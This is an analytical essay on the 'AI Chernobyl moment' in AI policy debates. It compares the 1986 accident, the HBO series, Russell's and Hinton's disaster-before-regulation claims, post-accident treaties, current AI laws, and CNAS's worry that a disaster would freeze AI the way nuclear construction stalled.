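# The "Chernobyl moment" in debates about AI regulation

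## The 1986 accident, the 2019 television series and their use in AI debates

In debates about AI policy, an "AI Chernobyl" or "Chernobyl moment" means a visible, large-scale disaster that people blame on AI and that changes public opinion and policy. The name refers to the nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine where a reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. Some who use the phrase predict that governments will regulate AI properly only after such a disaster. Others fear that a disaster would turn the public against AI and halt the industry's development, as they believe happened to nuclear power.

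A warning shot is a harmful or alarming event, short of the worst outcome, that reveals a danger while there is still time to act on it. A focusing event, a term from political science, is a sudden, harmful event that pushes a problem onto the policy agenda. An event can be one without being the other. For example, a failure inside a company may reveal a danger but never come to a legislature's attention, while a disaster may dominate politics for a year without teaching anyone much. Definitions of a warning shot also vary. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a catalogue of cases from the history of other technologies, quotes a much stricter definition that counts only global catastrophes and so would exclude Chernobyl.

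The same catalogue lists policy results of Chernobyl that fit both predictions. Governments agreed on two treaties, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance after them, and the Soviet Union promised more openness. Italy held a referendum and closed all its nuclear plants.

### The accident

The Chernobyl reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design in which graphite slows the neutrons and boiling water carries off the heat. The standard account of why it exploded is the International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually cited as INSAG-7 after the group of safety advisers who wrote it. The group had published an earlier report in September 1986, just after a meeting in Vienna at which Soviet experts blamed the operators for almost everything. By 1992 the advisers had changed their minds about much of this.

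The staff were running a safety test to find out whether a turbine, cut off from its steam, would spin long enough to keep the coolant pumps going. The plan called for the reactor to run at 700 megawatts of thermal power. WashU's *The cost of lies*, Sobotka and Loui's technical commentary on the television series, explains that Kiev's need for electricity delayed the test and that the delay spoiled the conditions for it. Fission produces iodine-135, which decays into xenon-135, and xenon-135 absorbs neutrons so strongly that it can stop a chain reaction. At steady power, neutrons destroy xenon as fast as it forms. When operators reduce power, the neutrons destroy less xenon while the iodine keeps decaying, so xenon builds up for some hours. Power at Chernobyl fell to 30 megawatts, and the operators could raise it only to 200 even after pulling out nearly all the control rods.

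Two properties of the design made this state dangerous. The first was what engineers call a positive void coefficient. Steam absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, so in these conditions more steam sped up the reaction, which produced more heat and more steam. The second was the design of the control rods. Each rod had a length of graphite below its absorbing part, and when the rod was fully raised, there were 1.25 metres of water below the graphite. As the rod dropped from this position, the graphite first displaced the water, which had been absorbing neutrons. The emergency shutdown therefore briefly sped up the reaction in the lower part of the core. Fully inserting the rods took 18 seconds.

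As the test began, four of the eight pumps slowed with the turbine, so less water flowed and more steam formed. The emergency shutdown then sent control rods down into the reactor. The advisers judged the falling rods "probably a decisive contributory factor", but acknowledged that nobody knows for certain what started the power surge.

The 1992 review cleared the operators of several charges. No rule had forbidden running the reactor below 700 megawatts, though one should have. The chief engineer had authorised them to disconnect the emergency core cooling. Normal procedure at low power required them to block an automatic trip that, according to the 1986 report, would have saved the reactor. They did let the operating reactivity margin, roughly the number of rods' worth of control left in the core, fall below the required minimum of 15. But the instruments for calculating it were about 50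 metres from the control desk, took 10 to 15 minutes per cycle and became unreliable during the test. The man at the desk probably did not know the figure, and the operators did not know that a low margin made the reactor unstable.

The IAEA advisers still faulted the staff. When the staff could not reach 700 megawatts, they changed the test on the spot instead of stopping, and the advisers used the word "reprehensibly" to describe this. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer in charge that night, never accepted even the advisers' revised version. In *Why INSAG has still got it wrong*, an article for the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, Dyatlov (1995) disputed their physics, in particular the assumption that water had begun to boil at the very bottom of the core.

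The advisers also used the word "reprehensible" about the designers. Engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had discovered the rod defect in 1983. The chief design engineer told the other RBMK plants about it and promised changes but made none, apparently because many people thought the dangerous conditions would never arise. A 1975 accident at a Leningrad reactor had already pointed to the instability, but Chernobyl's staff never learned what had caused that accident. The Soviet delegation left the rod defect out of its account in Vienna.

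Officials also hid the danger from the people living nearby. In *Ten times the Chernobyl television series lets artistic licence get in the way*, Smith (2019), who draws on years of research in the exclusion zone, calls the late response in Pripyat, the town serving the plant, unforgivable. In the following weeks, the authorities failed to stop people consuming food contaminated with radioactive iodine. Of some 20,000 thyroid cancers in the affected populations up to 2015, analysts attribute about 5,000 to radiation. Nearly all were treatable.

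The death toll depends on which deaths are counted. The official Soviet figure is 31. *How HBO Got It Wrong On Chernobyl* (Conca, 2019), written for the American Nuclear Society, adds 28 later deaths presumably caused by radiation, for a total of 59. Projections of cancer deaths over the following decades are far higher. AI Impacts cites a World Health Organization estimate of about 9,000, and the closing captions of the HBO series give a range of 4,000 to 93,000, according to Origins' *Chernobyl and the Cost of Lies*. These projections apply a small added risk to a very large population. Most of the projected deaths, if they occur, will be impossible to distinguish from ordinary cancer deaths, so the dispute is unlikely to end.

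### The HBO series

The American cable network HBO showed *Chernobyl* in five episodes between 6 May and 3 June 2019. Business Insider's *'Chernobyl' has become a big hit for HBO* (2019) put its cumulative audience at 8 million by mid-June. AP's *Ratings show no need to worry about HBO post-'Thrones'* gave 8 million as the average for each episode, which may be the same number described differently. By comparison, 19.3 million people watched the last episode of *Game of Thrones* within a day. Reviewing the series in the *American Historical Review*, the historian of science Alex Wellerstein (2019) cited Business Insider and mistakenly wrote that over half of HBO's subscribers had watched it. Business Insider's figure, 52%, is the share of the series' viewers who streamed it.

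The series opens with Valery Legasov, the chemist who led the Soviet investigation, speaking into a tape recorder: "What is the cost of lies?" Craig Mazin, who wrote the series, told *Slate* that "this was not an anti-nuclear polemic" (reprinted in World Nuclear News' *The drama and the facts about Chernobyl*) and that anyone who took it for one had missed the point. The target was a government that lied. Mazin told Refinery29 (2019) that the lesson was the harm done by going along with comfortable stories from either side in politics, and gave climate change as the present-day example.

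Specialists mostly accept the series' broad diagnosis but reject much of the detail. In *Why everyone should watch HBO's Chernobyl*, Klüppelberg, Evens and Gärdebo (2019), three historians of nuclear technology, think the series is right that society and politics caused the disaster along with faulty equipment. They add that neither Legasov nor the minister Boris Shcherbina attended the trial, where both give major speeches in the series. Mazin combined many people into the fictional scientist Ulana Khomyuk. Sobotka and Loui admired how the series handled the reactor physics.

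The worst error in the series is the scientists' fear that the melting core will set off a blast of two to four megatons, flatten Kiev and leave much of Europe uninhabitable. Smith points out that power reactors cannot explode like thermonuclear bombs, and Wellerstein adds that the script exaggerates even what a bomb of that size would do. The treatment of radiation sickness is nearly as bad. A firefighter's pregnant wife visits her husband in hospital, and her baby dies after supposedly absorbing the radiation in her place. Radiation sickness does not pass from one person to another in this way. Wellerstein thinks such mistakes matter more than the invented characters because they feed a fear of radiation that has done harm before. Physics World cites estimates that between 50,000 and 200,000 women ended wanted pregnancies after the accident out of unfounded alarm. Conca quotes a higher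 figure, more than a million, from Robert Gale, a physician who treated Chernobyl patients.

Critics disagree about the series' portrayal of Dyatlov, who bullies the younger operators into continuing past every warning sign. The history magazine Origins holds that the record supports this harsh portrait. Wellerstein objects that blaming Dyatlov was the Soviet state's own position in 1986 and a poor way to think about causes. INSAG-7 does not fully support either view. It condemned the decision to continue the test but placed more weight on a reactor that made ordinary errors dangerous.

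The series's theme of lies also fits the record less closely than it seems to. Soviet secrecy was real, and it misled the world in Vienna, but the designer had told the RBMK plants about the rod defect. The failure was more familiar than a conspiracy and harder to dramatize: people received the warning, thought the conditions unlikely and let the matter drop.

American viewers interpreted the series through their own politics. On 15 May 2019 the conservative writer Kurt Schlichter recommended it on Twitter with the comment "Leftism is contamination." Two weeks later the novelist Stephen King wrote that nobody could watch it without thinking of Donald Trump. The Fox News contributor Dan Bongino dismissed the comparison as the work of Hollywood elitists, and Mazin replied that loyalty to a broken governing party, or fear of it, had caused the disaster. *The Intercept* collected these exchanges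 and itself interpreted the series as a warning about Trump and climate change. *The Federalist*, a conservative magazine, ran an article on the "Deadly Perils of Statism".

People split along other lines over nuclear power. *HBO's Chernobyl Is Anti-nuclear Power Propaganda* (Byas, 2019) appeared in the right-wing *New American* on the day of the first episode. From the left, *HBO's 'Chernobyl'* in People's World criticized the series for giving a distorted picture of the Soviet Union. The title of Beyond Nuclear International's *TV series success has pro-nukers panicking* (2019) suggests that campaigners against nuclear power were delighted.

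These reactions came from committed people, several of them professional polemicists, and a drama watched 33 years later affects people less than fallout over their own town. Still, almost everyone in these disputes accepted that a reactor had exploded and that officials had lied about it, and they used those facts to support what they already believed. Anyone who expects an AI disaster to produce one particular policy has to explain why the public would interpret that disaster more uniformly.

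### Chernobyl in arguments about AI

The clearest use of the series in an AI argument is a 2021 post on LessWrong, a forum long interested in the dangers of advanced AI. *Could you have stopped Chernobyl?* asks the reader to imagine being a guard outside the control room on the night of the test. The guard hears a quarrel, walks in and finds the technicians warning that something is wrong with the reactor while Dyatlov orders them to continue. If the guard obeys Dyatlov, the reactor explodes. Throwing him out may prevent the explosion, but the guard will get no credit, because powerful people wanted the test finished and nobody can prove that a disaster would have followed. The post uses this scenario to ask whether people without expertise can do anything when the experts are failing.

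The author concedes that the Soviet system could still have produced another accident if one man had been removed. In the author's view, AI research is still at the stage of designing the reactor, with people signing off on flaws to protect their careers, and has not reached the night of the test. The author ultimately prefers the 2020 explosion in the port of Beirut as a model. Officials there had exchanged letters about a store of ammonium nitrate for years, and there was no control room to storm or single moment to intervene.

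Readers disputed the history. One wrote that the scriptwriter had invented the quarrel, citing an interview with Boris Stolyarchuk, who was in the control room, and referred the author to INSAG-7. This reader said that nothing that night had shown the staff the reactor was in trouble, and that the accident would probably have happened some weeks or months later even if Dyatlov had died that morning. Someone replied by quoting INSAG-7's passages on the improvised test and the withdrawn rods, and concluded that the drama's only error was to make Dyatlov the one negligent person in the room.

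The objector is right about the design, which could have led to a similar explosion in several other ways, but goes too far in saying that nothing looked wrong, because the operators knew they had failed to reach the planned power. The reply draws on the report's pages about the operators and omits its main revision, which moved the emphasis to the design. The correction is serious for the thought experiment, because the signal that a layman is supposed to act on came from the television version. If nobody in the room was protesting, the guard had no quarrel to overhear and no technicians to side with.

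Other readers questioned the analogy itself. One wrote that Chernobyl was a single experiment, whereas AI is a whole field that governments and companies will keep wanting to advance, with no control room where a moment of panic could help. This reader argued that safety would have to come from agreement among the experts, and that pressure from an angry public would only make them more resistant. Another suggested that Chernobyl's larger harm may have been the nuclear power that countries gave up afterwards, a smaller version of the feared freeze on AI.

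One commenter defended the series in reply to a reader who had brought up the fertiliser explosion in West, Texas. The explosion came within a month of the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing and killed more people, and the reader was puzzled that nobody who had made the decisions at the plant suffered any consequences. The commenter thought this made sense because popular stories teach that bad people cause bad events, but rarely that carelessness does, so the public cannot make sense of deaths caused by negligence. On this view, *Chernobyl* is valuable as a rare and well-made story about negligence. The argument has some force, but it is hard to reconcile with the complaint that the series gave its audience a villain.

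In a January 2025 thread, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could destroy humanity, argued that AI companies fall below Chernobyl's own safety standard. The claim depends on the accident, not the television series, and INSAG-7 largely establishes what the plant's standard was. Chernobyl had a written plan for the test, a rule that the chief engineer must approve the disconnection of emergency cooling, a numerical limit on how far operators could withdraw the rods, and a shutdown system, though a defective one. The Soviet Union also had written design requirements, and a state commission later found that the reactor did not meet them. All of these safeguards failed, so placing AI companies below Chernobyl is harsh criticism. But the plant's engineers could set a limit of 15 rods because physicists had understood chain reactions and xenon since the 1940s. An AI developer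 who wanted to match even that poor standard would need to know which quantity to limit, and that requires theory as well as diligence.

Beyond the LessWrong post, explicit references to the series by people who build or govern AI are hard to find. Marc Brooker, an Amazon engineer who now works on the safety of AI agents, wrote about the series within weeks of its finale. *Is Anatoly Dyatlov to blame?* (Brooker, 2019) covers safety culture and the blaming of operators but does not discuss AI. The computer scientist Stuart Russell tells a story about a chief executive who expects regulation only after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, but the story doesn't depend on the series, because the accident had been a byword for technological disaster for three decades before HBO filmed it. The evidence that the series shaped the AI debate is therefore weak. It consists of the LessWrong post, which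 borrows a scene, and the discussion beneath it.

Evidence that the series changed attitudes to nuclear power is also weak. Svetlana Alexievich, the Belarusian writer whose interviews supplied many of its scenes, has said that it changed how Belarusians see the accident, according to WISE International, an anti-nuclear network. She is well placed to judge but has an interest in the material. Wellerstein wanted someone to test whether people who had seen the series knew more about nuclear matters or held more misconceptions, and thought it too early to say. Research on films in general has found mixed effects on opinion. *Public opinion on nuclear energy* (Bisconti, 2019) reports on an American poll from the month before the premiere, so the poll can serve only as a baseline. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Energy and Public Opinion*, most regular surveys show support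 for nuclear energy rising over the past decade. That is evidence against a large and lasting scare, though the series could still have reduced support slightly.

In 2019, the year the series aired, the Levada Center, a Russian polling organisation, found that 30% of Russians thought a second Chernobyl was possible in the coming years, down from 69% in 2000, as The Moscow Times reported in *Russians' Fear of Chernobyl Repeat Hits Record Low, Poll Says* (2019). Levada did not compare viewers with non-viewers, and a five-episode series cannot explain a fall over nineteen years. Its sociologist Karina Pipiya thought that the generation that remembered the accident was dying out, and that the next one had grown up knowing Chernobyl through games, memes and television.

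## The claim that governments will regulate AI only after a disaster

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard university textbook on AI, has recounted a private conversation with the head of a leading AI company. The executive thought a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl was the best case, because it would make governments regulate AI. Russell told the story twice in December 2025 and again in Delhi in February 2026.

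### Russell's story and Hinton's prediction

Russell's emphasis differs between tellings. In a press interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), Damian Whitworth quotes Russell as saying that the executive saw an arms race that no company could leave and only governments could stop, and did not expect them to stop it without a Chernobyl-scale disaster. On a podcast, The Diary Of CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), Russell added that the executive had talked to governments and "they won't do it". The executive saw two possible futures, a Chernobyl-scale disaster that leads to regulation or a complete loss of control over AI, and Russell said he saw the same two. In the February version, in NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, Russell said that a disaster "would get governments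 to regulate". NDTV's opening paragraph attributes to him the stronger view that nothing else would, but he did not say so in that version.

Russell will not name the executive. He said on the podcast that he had not spoken to Sam Altman of OpenAI about the subject. Russell is the only source for every version of the story.

Even if Russell's memory is exact, the story is evidence only of what one executive believes about politics. The executive has apparently tried to persuade governments, which gives the belief some weight, but also has a motive for holding it. If only governments can end the race and they will not act until people die, nobody can blame the company for continuing. Russell makes a similar excuse for all the main chief executives. In February he told the news agency AFP that each "wants to disarm" but would be replaced for trying (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian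 roulette’ in the AI arms race*). Yet on the podcast he also blamed government inaction on money from a pro-acceleration faction in Silicon Valley. If he is right, the executive's forecast is partly about the industry's own conduct.

Russell uses "Chernobyl-scale" loosely. The scenarios he gave Whitworth were a coordinated attack on financial markets, cyberattacks on global communications, a war or civil conflict set off by manipulating opinion, and a small engineered pandemic. He thought each could cause thousands or millions of deaths and cost from several hundred billion dollars to trillions. Millions of deaths would be far more than even the highest projections for Chernobyl.

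Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told *The Guardian* in an interview published on 3 November 2026 that "either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl." *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style “Blackout”* (Frank Landymore, 2026) summarized the interview for the website Futurism. Hinton meant an attack on energy generation, by AI systems acting alone or by people directing them, that causes a "massive brownout" and takes down the financial system or power grids for an extended period. He thought the world could recover and that the shock "may be enough" to make "world leaders other than Trump" pay attention. The exception is a large one because most of the leading AI companies are American.

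Unlike most statements about a coming AI Chernobyl, the prediction can be proved wrong, because it has a deadline of the end of 2027. But it concerns attention rather than regulation. Hinton himself wants AI development slowed down now, according to Siobhan Kennedy (2026) in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*.

### The rules Russell wants first

Russell doesn't want governments to wait either. Fortune (2023) reported in September that he had called for governments to set red lines for AI systems. By the time of the podcast, he was asking for something close to nuclear licensing, in which a developer would have to prove that its system had less than a 1 in 100 million chance per year of causing human extinction or a loss of control.

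Russell reached this figure by comparing AI with other risks. Society accepts about a 1 in a million chance per year of a meltdown at a nuclear plant, and the best plants achieve 1 in 10 million. An asteroid strike large enough to cause extinction happens perhaps once in 500 million years. He reasoned that the limit for AI should be stricter than the limit for reactors because extinction is much worse than a meltdown. Nuclear operators also have to support their figures with a mathematical analysis of components, backup systems and procedures. At the NDTV summit, Russell asked governments to set a separate limit for each type of harm. He told Whitworth that the best hope of enforcement was computer chips that check whether software is safe before running it.

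Russell says that AI companies exceed his limit on annual risk by a factor of millions, citing the 25% chance of catastrophe given by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The comparison is rough because Amodei's figure is not annual. If the risk were spread evenly over 25 years, it would be about 1.1% a year, roughly a million times the limit. Russell calls such estimates guesses by people who do not know how their systems work.

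According to Russell, the companies reply that they do not know how to produce such a proof, so there cannot be such a rule. He finds this outrageous and insists that he is not proposing a ban. In practice, the rule would stop the most capable systems until somebody worked out how to prove them safe, and governments would find it far harder to adopt than a requirement to publish test results. Russell also has doubts about the politics. Asked whether he would press a button that stopped AI progress forever, he said "Not yet". When the host made it his only chance, Russell said he would probably press it, because it would be so hard to get the United States to regulate for safety.

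### Whether a disaster would be the better outcome

The executive's remark combines three claims: that effective rules will not come without a disaster, that a disaster would bring them, and that a future with the disaster is therefore better than one without it. People can accept either of the first two and still reject the third. Hinton, for instance, makes only the second claim, and he makes it cautiously.

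A short calculation shows what the conclusion requires. Let X be the loss from a far worse catastrophe, p its probability without effective rules and q its probability with them. If no rules ever come, the expected loss is pX. Now suppose a smaller disaster happens first, with losses D, and has a chance r of bringing effective rules. The expected loss becomes D + rqX + (1 − r)pX. This is smaller than pX only if

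D < r(p − q)X.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the smaller disaster kills 1 million people and has a 25% chance of producing effective rules, which cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 6%. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, the smaller disaster prevents an expected 0.25 × 0.04 × 8 billion, or 80 million, deaths, far more than it causes. Even if the chance of effective rules is only 1%, it prevents an expected 3.2 million. But if the catastrophe would kill 50 million people and the chance is 25%, the smaller disaster prevents an expected 500,000 deaths, fewer than it causes.

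Anyone who thinks AI could plausibly kill everyone will find the inequality easy to satisfy, almost whatever they believe about politics, which is a reason to be suspicious of it. The calculation compares a disaster with doing nothing and assumes there is no less deadly way to get the same rules. If a public campaign or a harmless incident had the same 25% chance of producing them, the disaster would add a million deaths without making the rules more likely. The calculation also assumes that a disaster which fails to bring rules leaves p unchanged, although a frightened government might respond by speeding up its own military AI. The disaster is the "best case" only if the executive is right that nothing else will lead to regulation.

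### What governments agreed after 1986

The aftermath of Chernobyl is the obvious place to look for evidence of how likely a disaster is to bring effective rules. The accident led to three treaties and an association of nuclear plant operators.

| Agreement | Dates | What members undertake |
|---|---|---|
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident | Adopted September 1986, in force October 1986 | To tell the IAEA and any state that may be affected, without delay, about an accident that could send radioactive material across borders |
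| Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency | Adopted September 1986, in force February 1987 | To cooperate on emergency help and answer requests promptly, with no duty to grant them |
| World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) | Founded May 1989 | To share operating experience and accept inspection by other operators, as members of a private association outside treaty law |
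| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Adopted June 1994, in force October 1996 | To license civil nuclear power plants, keep the regulator separate from bodies that promote nuclear power, and submit national reports to other members for review |

Two treaties within five months is very fast, and they probably would not have come so soon without the accident. But both cover what states owe one another after an accident, and neither would have made the Chernobyl reactor safer. The agreement closest to what Russell wants, which bans operating a plant without a licence, took eight years. It leaves detailed standards to each country and relies on criticism from other members, with no penalties. Chernobyl's three surviving reactors were modified and returned to service after the accident, and the last ran until December 2000.

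Earlier preparation also did much to speed up the first two treaties. The IAEA already existed, the Soviet Union was a member, and the agency had issued guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. Fallout had crossed borders, and its source was soon clear after workers at a Swedish plant detected it. Other nuclear accidents led to less. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 produced no treaty, though American operators set up the inspection body on which WANO was later modelled. The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, but the IAEA's members responded with a non-binding action plan.

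COVID-19 casts doubt on the idea that a large death toll is enough to bring about strong regulation. Governments reported about seven million deaths to the World Health Organization, and the true number is certainly higher. In December 2021, the organization's members agreed to negotiate a treaty, which they adopted in May 2025. The treaty has no enforcement powers, the United States stayed out, and negotiators postponed the difficult question of how countries should share dangerous pathogens and the vaccines developed from them. Governments also never agreed on how the pandemic began.

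Disasters do lead to new rules, sometimes quickly. The rules that come quickly tend to be ones officials had already drafted, and they often do not cover the dangerous activity itself. In the calculation, r is the chance of *effective* rules, which is lower than the chance of some new agreement.

### AI laws passed without a disaster

Taken literally, the claim that governments will not regulate AI without a disaster is false. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, and it appeared in the EU's official journal in July 2024. The Commission's *AI Act* page calls it the first legal framework on AI anywhere. That description is fair if it refers to comprehensive laws, but China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. The Act sets duties according to risk. Developers of "high-risk" systems must show that the systems meet its requirements before selling them. During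 the negotiations, the Council and the Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT.

In June 2026, however, the European Parliament adopted amendments that delayed parts of the EU AI Act. Officials promoted them as simplification. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the main high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months late, and others in August 2028. A duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system took effect as planned on 2 August 2026. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the law will take full effect in 2028. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendments were mostly cosmetic and only bought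 the EU time.

California passed SB 53, its law on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, and they may not punish employees who raise concerns. Bove reported in February that the Trump administration had sought to scrap most state AI rules. In May, Fortune (2026) reported that more than 60 of Trump's allies had urged him to require testing and approval before release, and that he had abruptly postponed signing an order for more oversight. Pressure for federal oversight had grown without a disaster, but had not yet succeeded.

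None of these laws comes close to meeting Russell's standard. SB 53 requires disclosure, and the AI Act does not require anyone to show that the chance of extinction is below a given figure. A defender of the executive could reasonably argue that, without a disaster, governments pass laws that companies can tolerate and then postpone the demanding parts. That version of the claim is consistent with the evidence so far, but it is much narrower than "they won't do it". It also has to account for China, where, Russell told Whitworth, developers must submit their systems to rigorous government testing.

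The narrower claim is not a general rule about technology either. Governments adopted a framework treaty on the ozone layer in March 1985, two months before British scientists published their discovery of a hole in it over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 then required cuts in the chemicals responsible, and countries have since eliminated 98% of them compared with 1990. The hole was a warning shot, but no disaster had forced governments to act. The chemical company DuPont had profitable substitutes and came to support regulation, which helped greatly. AI companies have nothing comparable to switch to. Russell believes superintelligent AI can be made safe, but told Whitworth that the way to do it is "not the path we're following".

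### Politicians whose own lives are at risk

In *Warning Shots: A Theory*, a post from the second half of 2026, the AI researcher David Scott Krueger rejects the idea that people must die before governments act. Many people have told Krueger they hope for a warning shot, which he finds grim. He has watched concern about AI grow for more than 15 years, and very fast since the start of 2026. He thinks job losses, smaller incidents or public statements could create the political will to act.

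Krueger's new argument is that people have been comparing AI with the wrong cases. Politicians could usually put off acting on earlier dangers because the eventual disaster was unlikely to kill them. A single AI incident could kill everyone, politicians included, and might come without warning. Once leaders understand this, Krueger expects them to treat AI as they would a possible war with a rival power. He considers nuclear weapons the best precedent, since governments grasped the danger before anyone had set off a bomb, and after the Second World War both superpowers at least professed to want complete disarmament.

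The precedent is weaker than Krueger suggests. When governments recognized the power of the bomb, they built their own. Talks on international control failed, and the Soviet Union tested its first weapon in 1949. The first treaty to restrict nuclear testing came in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, a near miss in which leaders on both sides had reason to fear for their lives. The crisis supports Krueger on one point, because it moved governments to act without a nuclear explosion, but it does not show that an argument alone would have done so.

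One commenter raised roughly this objection. The commenter wrote that Krueger assumes politicians and the public will recognize the danger through reasoning, whereas most people's beliefs are emotional and change when something visceral happens to them. The experience need not be real, and the commenter suggested detailed scenarios of how AI might go wrong, short films or even a video game. If these worked, they would change minds with far less harm than a disaster. However, HBO's *Chernobyl* was extremely vivid, and there is little evidence that it changed what its viewers thought about nuclear power.

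## The claim that a disaster would freeze AI as nuclear power stalled

The executive in Russell's story hopes that a disaster would make governments regulate AI. Others fear that it would make the public reject AI altogether, and they cite nuclear power as the precedent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has made this case in the most detail. CNAS published *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* in March 2025, while the Trump administration was drafting a plan for American dominance in AI.

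### From an accident to a lost lead

The argument begins with one large accident in cybersecurity, critical infrastructure or biotechnology. Hackers might exploit hidden flaws in code that AI has written, or a future system might teach novices to make a biological weapon. Most Americans are already more concerned than excited about AI, so CNAS expects an accident to turn opinion sharply against it. Politicians would respond by passing many restrictive rules, and development would stall. China could then overtake the United States in the economic and military uses of AI, and other countries would look to Europe or China for a model of regulation.

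In the full text of its commentary, published on the website Just Security, CNAS proposes modest remedies. It wants the government to keep its experts at the AI Safety Institute, who test the most advanced models and whose jobs were then under threat. It also wants a central system for reporting AI incidents and an agreement with companies on who does what in a crisis. Testing and reporting could reveal a danger early. A response plan would not prevent an accident, but a competent response might limit the loss of trust. The commentary is in effect an argument for light regulation now, addressed to people who dislike regulation but would dislike the reaction to a disaster more.

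Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, prefers a different precedent. In February 2026 he told *The Guardian* that the Hindenburg disaster "destroyed global interest in airships" and that AI runs a real risk of a similar moment. A month later, Tangermann quoted the remark in a Futurism article, *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event*, and summarized a report in *The Economist* that AI executives fear a catastrophe of this kind. He adds that they see it as a question of when. The only executive he quotes, Dario Amodei, doubts whether society is mature enough for the power AI will bring, but doesn't predict a backlash in the quoted remark.

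The Hindenburg burned in New Jersey in May 1937, killing 36 people. By then Britain had given up on airships after a crash in 1930, and the US Navy had lost its two largest in bad weather. Aeroplanes would begin carrying paying passengers across the Atlantic two years later, so the fire ended airship travel when its customers were about to get a better alternative. If nuclear power was in a similar position in 1979, its stall is a poor guide to how an accident would affect a thriving technology.

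### The figures of 72 and 90 percent

According to CNAS, statistical analysis links Three Mile Island to a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide, and countries were over 90% less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl than before it. The most likely source is Fuhrmann's *Splitting Atoms* (2011), which covers 123 countries from 1965 to 2000 and finds that major accidents substantially reduced the chance of reactor construction, especially in democracies and in countries new to nuclear power.

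Fuhrmann used a logit model, which estimates how various factors change the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, in this case whether a country builds reactors. The factors include its economic development, its dependence on imported energy and the two accidents. If CNAS took its figures from this model, the 72% is a fall in the probability that a country builds, not in the number of reactors. A country that starts six reactors counts the same as a country that starts one. The accident variables only mark off periods of time, so they also pick up any other changes in those years that the model leaves out. The data end in 2000, so they exclude China's large building programme.

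*Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013) found a different result for Three Mile Island. It measured how much reactor capacity each of 31 countries began building each year from 1965 to 2009, controlling for energy use, the previous year's construction and lasting differences between countries. Chernobyl had a large negative effect worldwide. Three Mile Island had a severe effect in the United States, but its estimated worldwide effect was almost exactly zero.

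Csereklyei's model implies that Chernobyl reduced the capacity countries started building each year by 56%. She reads the coefficient of −0.82 as meaning that they would have started 82% more without the accident, but the model uses logarithms, so the coefficient means multiplying construction by e^−0.82, or 0.44. When she adds a general downward trend over time, the coefficient shrinks to −0.54, a fall of 42%. Both percentages also depend on her decision to add one megawatt to every figure, which she made because zero has no logarithm and a country started no reactors in at least half of the observations.

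Csereklyei also chose how long each accident's effect lasted by trying 30,504 combinations for each country and keeping the one that fitted best. This makes it easier to find effects, including ones that cannot be real. In her results, a 1969 accident at Lucens, a small Swiss reactor, depresses construction in Russia until 2005. She calls some of the country results highly questionable. Both studies support a large fall after Chernobyl, though its size is uncertain. The evidence for CNAS's worldwide figure for Three Mile Island is much weaker.

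### Costs, demand and cheap fuel

American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only two in 1978, the year before Three Mile Island. Reactors had become much more expensive. According to Palladium's *How America Lost the Atomic Age* (2023), the cheaper ones cost around $1,000 per kilowatt to build in the late 1960s, and those finished just before the accident cost closer to $2,500, excluding interest. Demand for the steady power that large plants supply had grown by 6 to 7% a year in the 1960s, but that growth ended with the 1973 oil crisis. Hultman and Koomey calculate in *Three Mile Island* (2013) that 40% of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident.

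The decline was not only American. DIW Berlin, a German economic research institute, dates the fall in new reactor building to 1975. The number under construction kept rising for a while because reactors take years to finish. It peaked at 233 in 1979 and fell to 120 by 1987, according to *The Nuclear Renaissance* (2020). Fewer projects had been starting for some time before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, but those two numbers alone make the accident look like the turning point.

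Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, defend the older view that the Three Mile Island accident was decisive. They point out that even if 40% of cancellations came before the accident, most came after it. Utilities abandoned 32 reactors in mid-construction between 1980 and 1984, compared with three before the accident. To estimate what would have happened without the accident, they build a "synthetic" United States from a weighted mix of other countries. They conclude that the country could have had 200 more reactors today.

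The cancellations are good evidence that things got worse for nuclear power, but the estimate of 200 reactors is hard to believe. It assumes that American utilities would have done what utilities in other countries did, but in countries such as France a state-owned utility could keep building when private companies could not afford to. Some of the late cancellations also stemmed from orders placed in the boom of the early 1970s. Those reactors were still under construction ten years later, when their owners discovered that they did not need the power. One group of utilities in Washington State tried to build five plants of three different designs and eventually defaulted on its bonds.

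Stricter licensing and local opposition after the Three Mile Island accident delayed plants already under construction and made them more expensive. The accident probably deepened and prolonged a slump that costs and weak demand had begun.

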